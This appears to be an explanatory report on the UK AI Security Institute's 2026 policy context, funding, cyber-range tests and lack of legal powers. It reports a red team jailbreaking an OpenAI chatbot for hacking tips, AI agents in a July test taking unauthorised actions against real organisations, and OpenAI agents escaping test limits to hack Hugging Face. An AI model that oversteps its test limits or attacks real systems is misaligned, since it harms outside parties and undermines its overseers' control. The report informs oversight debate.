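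Burnham had other reasons to act besides the letter. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and he told MPs that some people in the companies were asking for intervention. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The letter probably gave an existing plan more authority and urgency.

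He proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

The second and third would help with the problem of late evidence by letting outsiders see what is happening inside the companies. The fourth may be awkward for a country worried about sovereignty. If keeping models from bad actors means discouraging developers from publishing weights, Britain would have fewer models that no foreign supplier could switch off.

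Burnham wants G20 countries to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where he will host the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Burnham offered other governments its expertise. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but that money has to cover cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI.

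None of this is binding on companies yet. Burnham asked the developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which is still close to Sunak's voluntary approach. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its use of AI in safety work. He asked whether the companies would really accept the new principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them directly and that even they were becoming worried, which leaves open whether they would let inspectors in.

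No expert appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the letter in its first week. Early commentary focused more on how much Britain could do. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, for the think tank Chatham House, argued that Britain could use its presidency to lead on global guardrails but would need the support of the United States and China. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought the prime minister's timetable could "shift dramatically", and Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but it committed them to very little. Letting independent experts check the work of their leading AI companies would be a much bigger concession.

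## What can the institute do, and where does it fall short?

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute that Sunak had founded. The party's manifesto went further than his voluntary approach and promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who had called for such rules after Bletchley, became technology secretary. The institute has now worked under three prime ministers, but Labour still hasn't put these rules into law.

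On 14 February 2025 Kyle changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement.

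The institute still studies the wider dangers of AI under its new name. It lists alignment (whether models behave as intended), human control of AI systems and models' ability to evade that control among its research areas. It also studies how AI influences people, and a study it published in 2025 found that chatbots can sway political opinions. Chris Summerfield, whom Hogarth hired to lead work on societal impacts, is now one of its two research directors. The main loss is work on bias, which had never been prominent in the institute's published results. The current programme offers little to anyone who thinks discriminatory software is the main harm from AI.

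### Size, leadership and place in government

The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, at least three times as many as it reported in May 2024. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star.

De Zoete runs the institute with Nate Burnikell, who has worked there since it began, and Hogarth is its chair. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had designed the institute's evaluations, and she left the post within about two months of the new director's arrival.

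Sources from late 2026 disagree about which part of government the institute belongs to. Its website still placed it in DSIT in December, but Burnham had abolished that ministry in July. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) said at the time that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that a September letter from ministers assigned it to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. These two accounts are compatible, because the new office contains both No 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The website is probably out of date and the institute now answers to the centre of government, though no public notice seems to confirm that the transfer is complete.

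The move could make the institute a little more independent. The business department took over AI investment and growth, so the officials who court AI companies no longer work in the same department as the people who test those companies' models. But the separation is partial, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both departments.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of its hardest test of hacking ability so far, a cyber range called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small and weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's earlier ranges contained a weakness that the designers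 had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so a model had to discover its own way in.

The institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. The testers told it to take administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further help.

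| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable | not applicable |

OpenAI developed all three models. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote on X.

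The test had important limits, and the institute set many of them out in its technical report. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.
- Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them.
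- A router set up wrongly gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected equipment.

The lack of defenders probably matters most, since a good security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The router error means the models could skip a stage of the attack, so "solved in every run" somewhat overstates what they did. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

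Some of the tests' limits could lead them to understate the risk. Real attackers can often get in more easily through neglected equipment, and the institute noted that the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human guiding them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The institute's tests gave the government useful evidence. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, giving it the company's own "Critical" rating for cyber capability. The institute's results supported that rating, so the National Cyber Security Centre could tell British organisations to reassess their defences without taking OpenAI's word for the danger.

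### Whether testing makes models safer

The evidence that companies fix what the institute finds is weaker. Xander Davies leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In spring 2026 his team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team shares its findings with the companies. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told The New York Times, in an article that The Star republished.

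This is the institute's own account, and it does not identify any specific change OpenAI made. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but that does not show that the vulnerabilities were fixed. Companies have an obvious reason to fix a weakness they are told about, so Davies is probably right in many cases. A published count of the weaknesses reported and fixed would be much better evidence.

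Testing has also caused harm. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and had disabled some safety filters.

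The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was resuming most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

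The institute deserves credit for its quick disclosure. But live monitoring is a fairly basic precaution for a test that gives a hacking agent internet access, and it is worrying that the institute added it only afterwards. Developers have had similar failures. The same month, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

### Dependence on goodwill

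The institute has no legal right to see an unreleased model. This had been true since the 2023 negotiations, but it became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

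The White House dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American position on international safety work. The institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, so the interruption seems to have done little lasting damage. But Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, so pressure from Washington may not fully explain the decision.

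A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would help with a reluctant company, but much less with a determined American government. If the law conflicted with a White House request, a company would probably follow the White House and might release its model later in Britain.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, with its free Inspect software as a common standard, and to research ways of verifying what AI systems and their developers are doing. These are sensible additions, but they can't replace early access. If the institute could test models only after release, criminals could find out what the models can do as soon as the government does.

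### No power to stop a release

Even with full access, the institute can only advise. If it thought a model too dangerous to release, the developer could release it anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne, raised this problem in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, identified ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs also found too little control over how developers use models internally before release, and too few safeguards when a developer publishes a model's weights, which it cannot take back.

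Sunak gave the usual defence, that companies are more open with testers who are not looking for reasons to act against them. This argument has some merit. The committee itself said that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's "invaluable work" possible, and wanted the government to protect it.

One solution would be to keep the institute as an adviser and give ministers or a separate regulator the power to stop a release. Companies might still volunteer less information, knowing that a bad result could lead to a ban. Drug companies, however, give regulators their trial results because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. But AI testers also benefit from informal help, such as engineers explaining how a model works, which a law cannot easily compel. It is therefore uncertain whether legal powers would leave the institute better informed, but they would let the government act when it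 disagreed with a company.

### Secrecy and independence

The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how to get weapons advice from a chatbot would help people who wanted that advice, and companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models with testers who published everything. The institute has been frank about the limits of Zero Energy and its own failure in July.

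The institute decides what outsiders see, so they cannot tell whether the published results are typical. The institute's own knowledge is also limited, because companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether dependence on the companies has softened the institute's conclusions. The institute has an incentive to be gentle, because a company that felt badly treated could stop cooperating. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Many of its staff also came from the companies whose models they now test.

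No documented case has emerged of the institute toning down a finding. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it softens its findings. But outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had softened a private report.

Personal conflicts of interest are easier to manage. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic, as he had agreed to do, and called the choice "expensive". The Star said in 2026 that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion.

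A more awkward case arose in September 2026, when Anthropic gave a senior lobbying role to Matt Clifford, who still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Officials had already agreed that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). He nevertheless resigned as chair within days of the announcement. Although the dispute concerned ARIA and not the institute, it shows how easily people move between the small group who built Britain's AI policy and the companies that policy is meant to check.

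### The law that Labour promised

The new government set out its programme in the King's Speech of July 2024 and said it would seek to establish suitable legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the committee of MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

The hacking of Hugging Face put new pressure on ministers. On 4 September 2026 Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not announce a bill. In October Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

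Byrne's committee wants new laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The programme is so broad that a government that can't agree on where to start may praise it without enacting it. The gaps that matter most for the institute are that it has no legal right to test models and no power to stop their release. A short bill could address both without settling the committee's other proposals.

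Mandatory incident reporting would also be a fairly modest step. The Trump administration had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but in October it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain, which had set out to lead the world on AI safety, had no such requirement when the committee reported in November.
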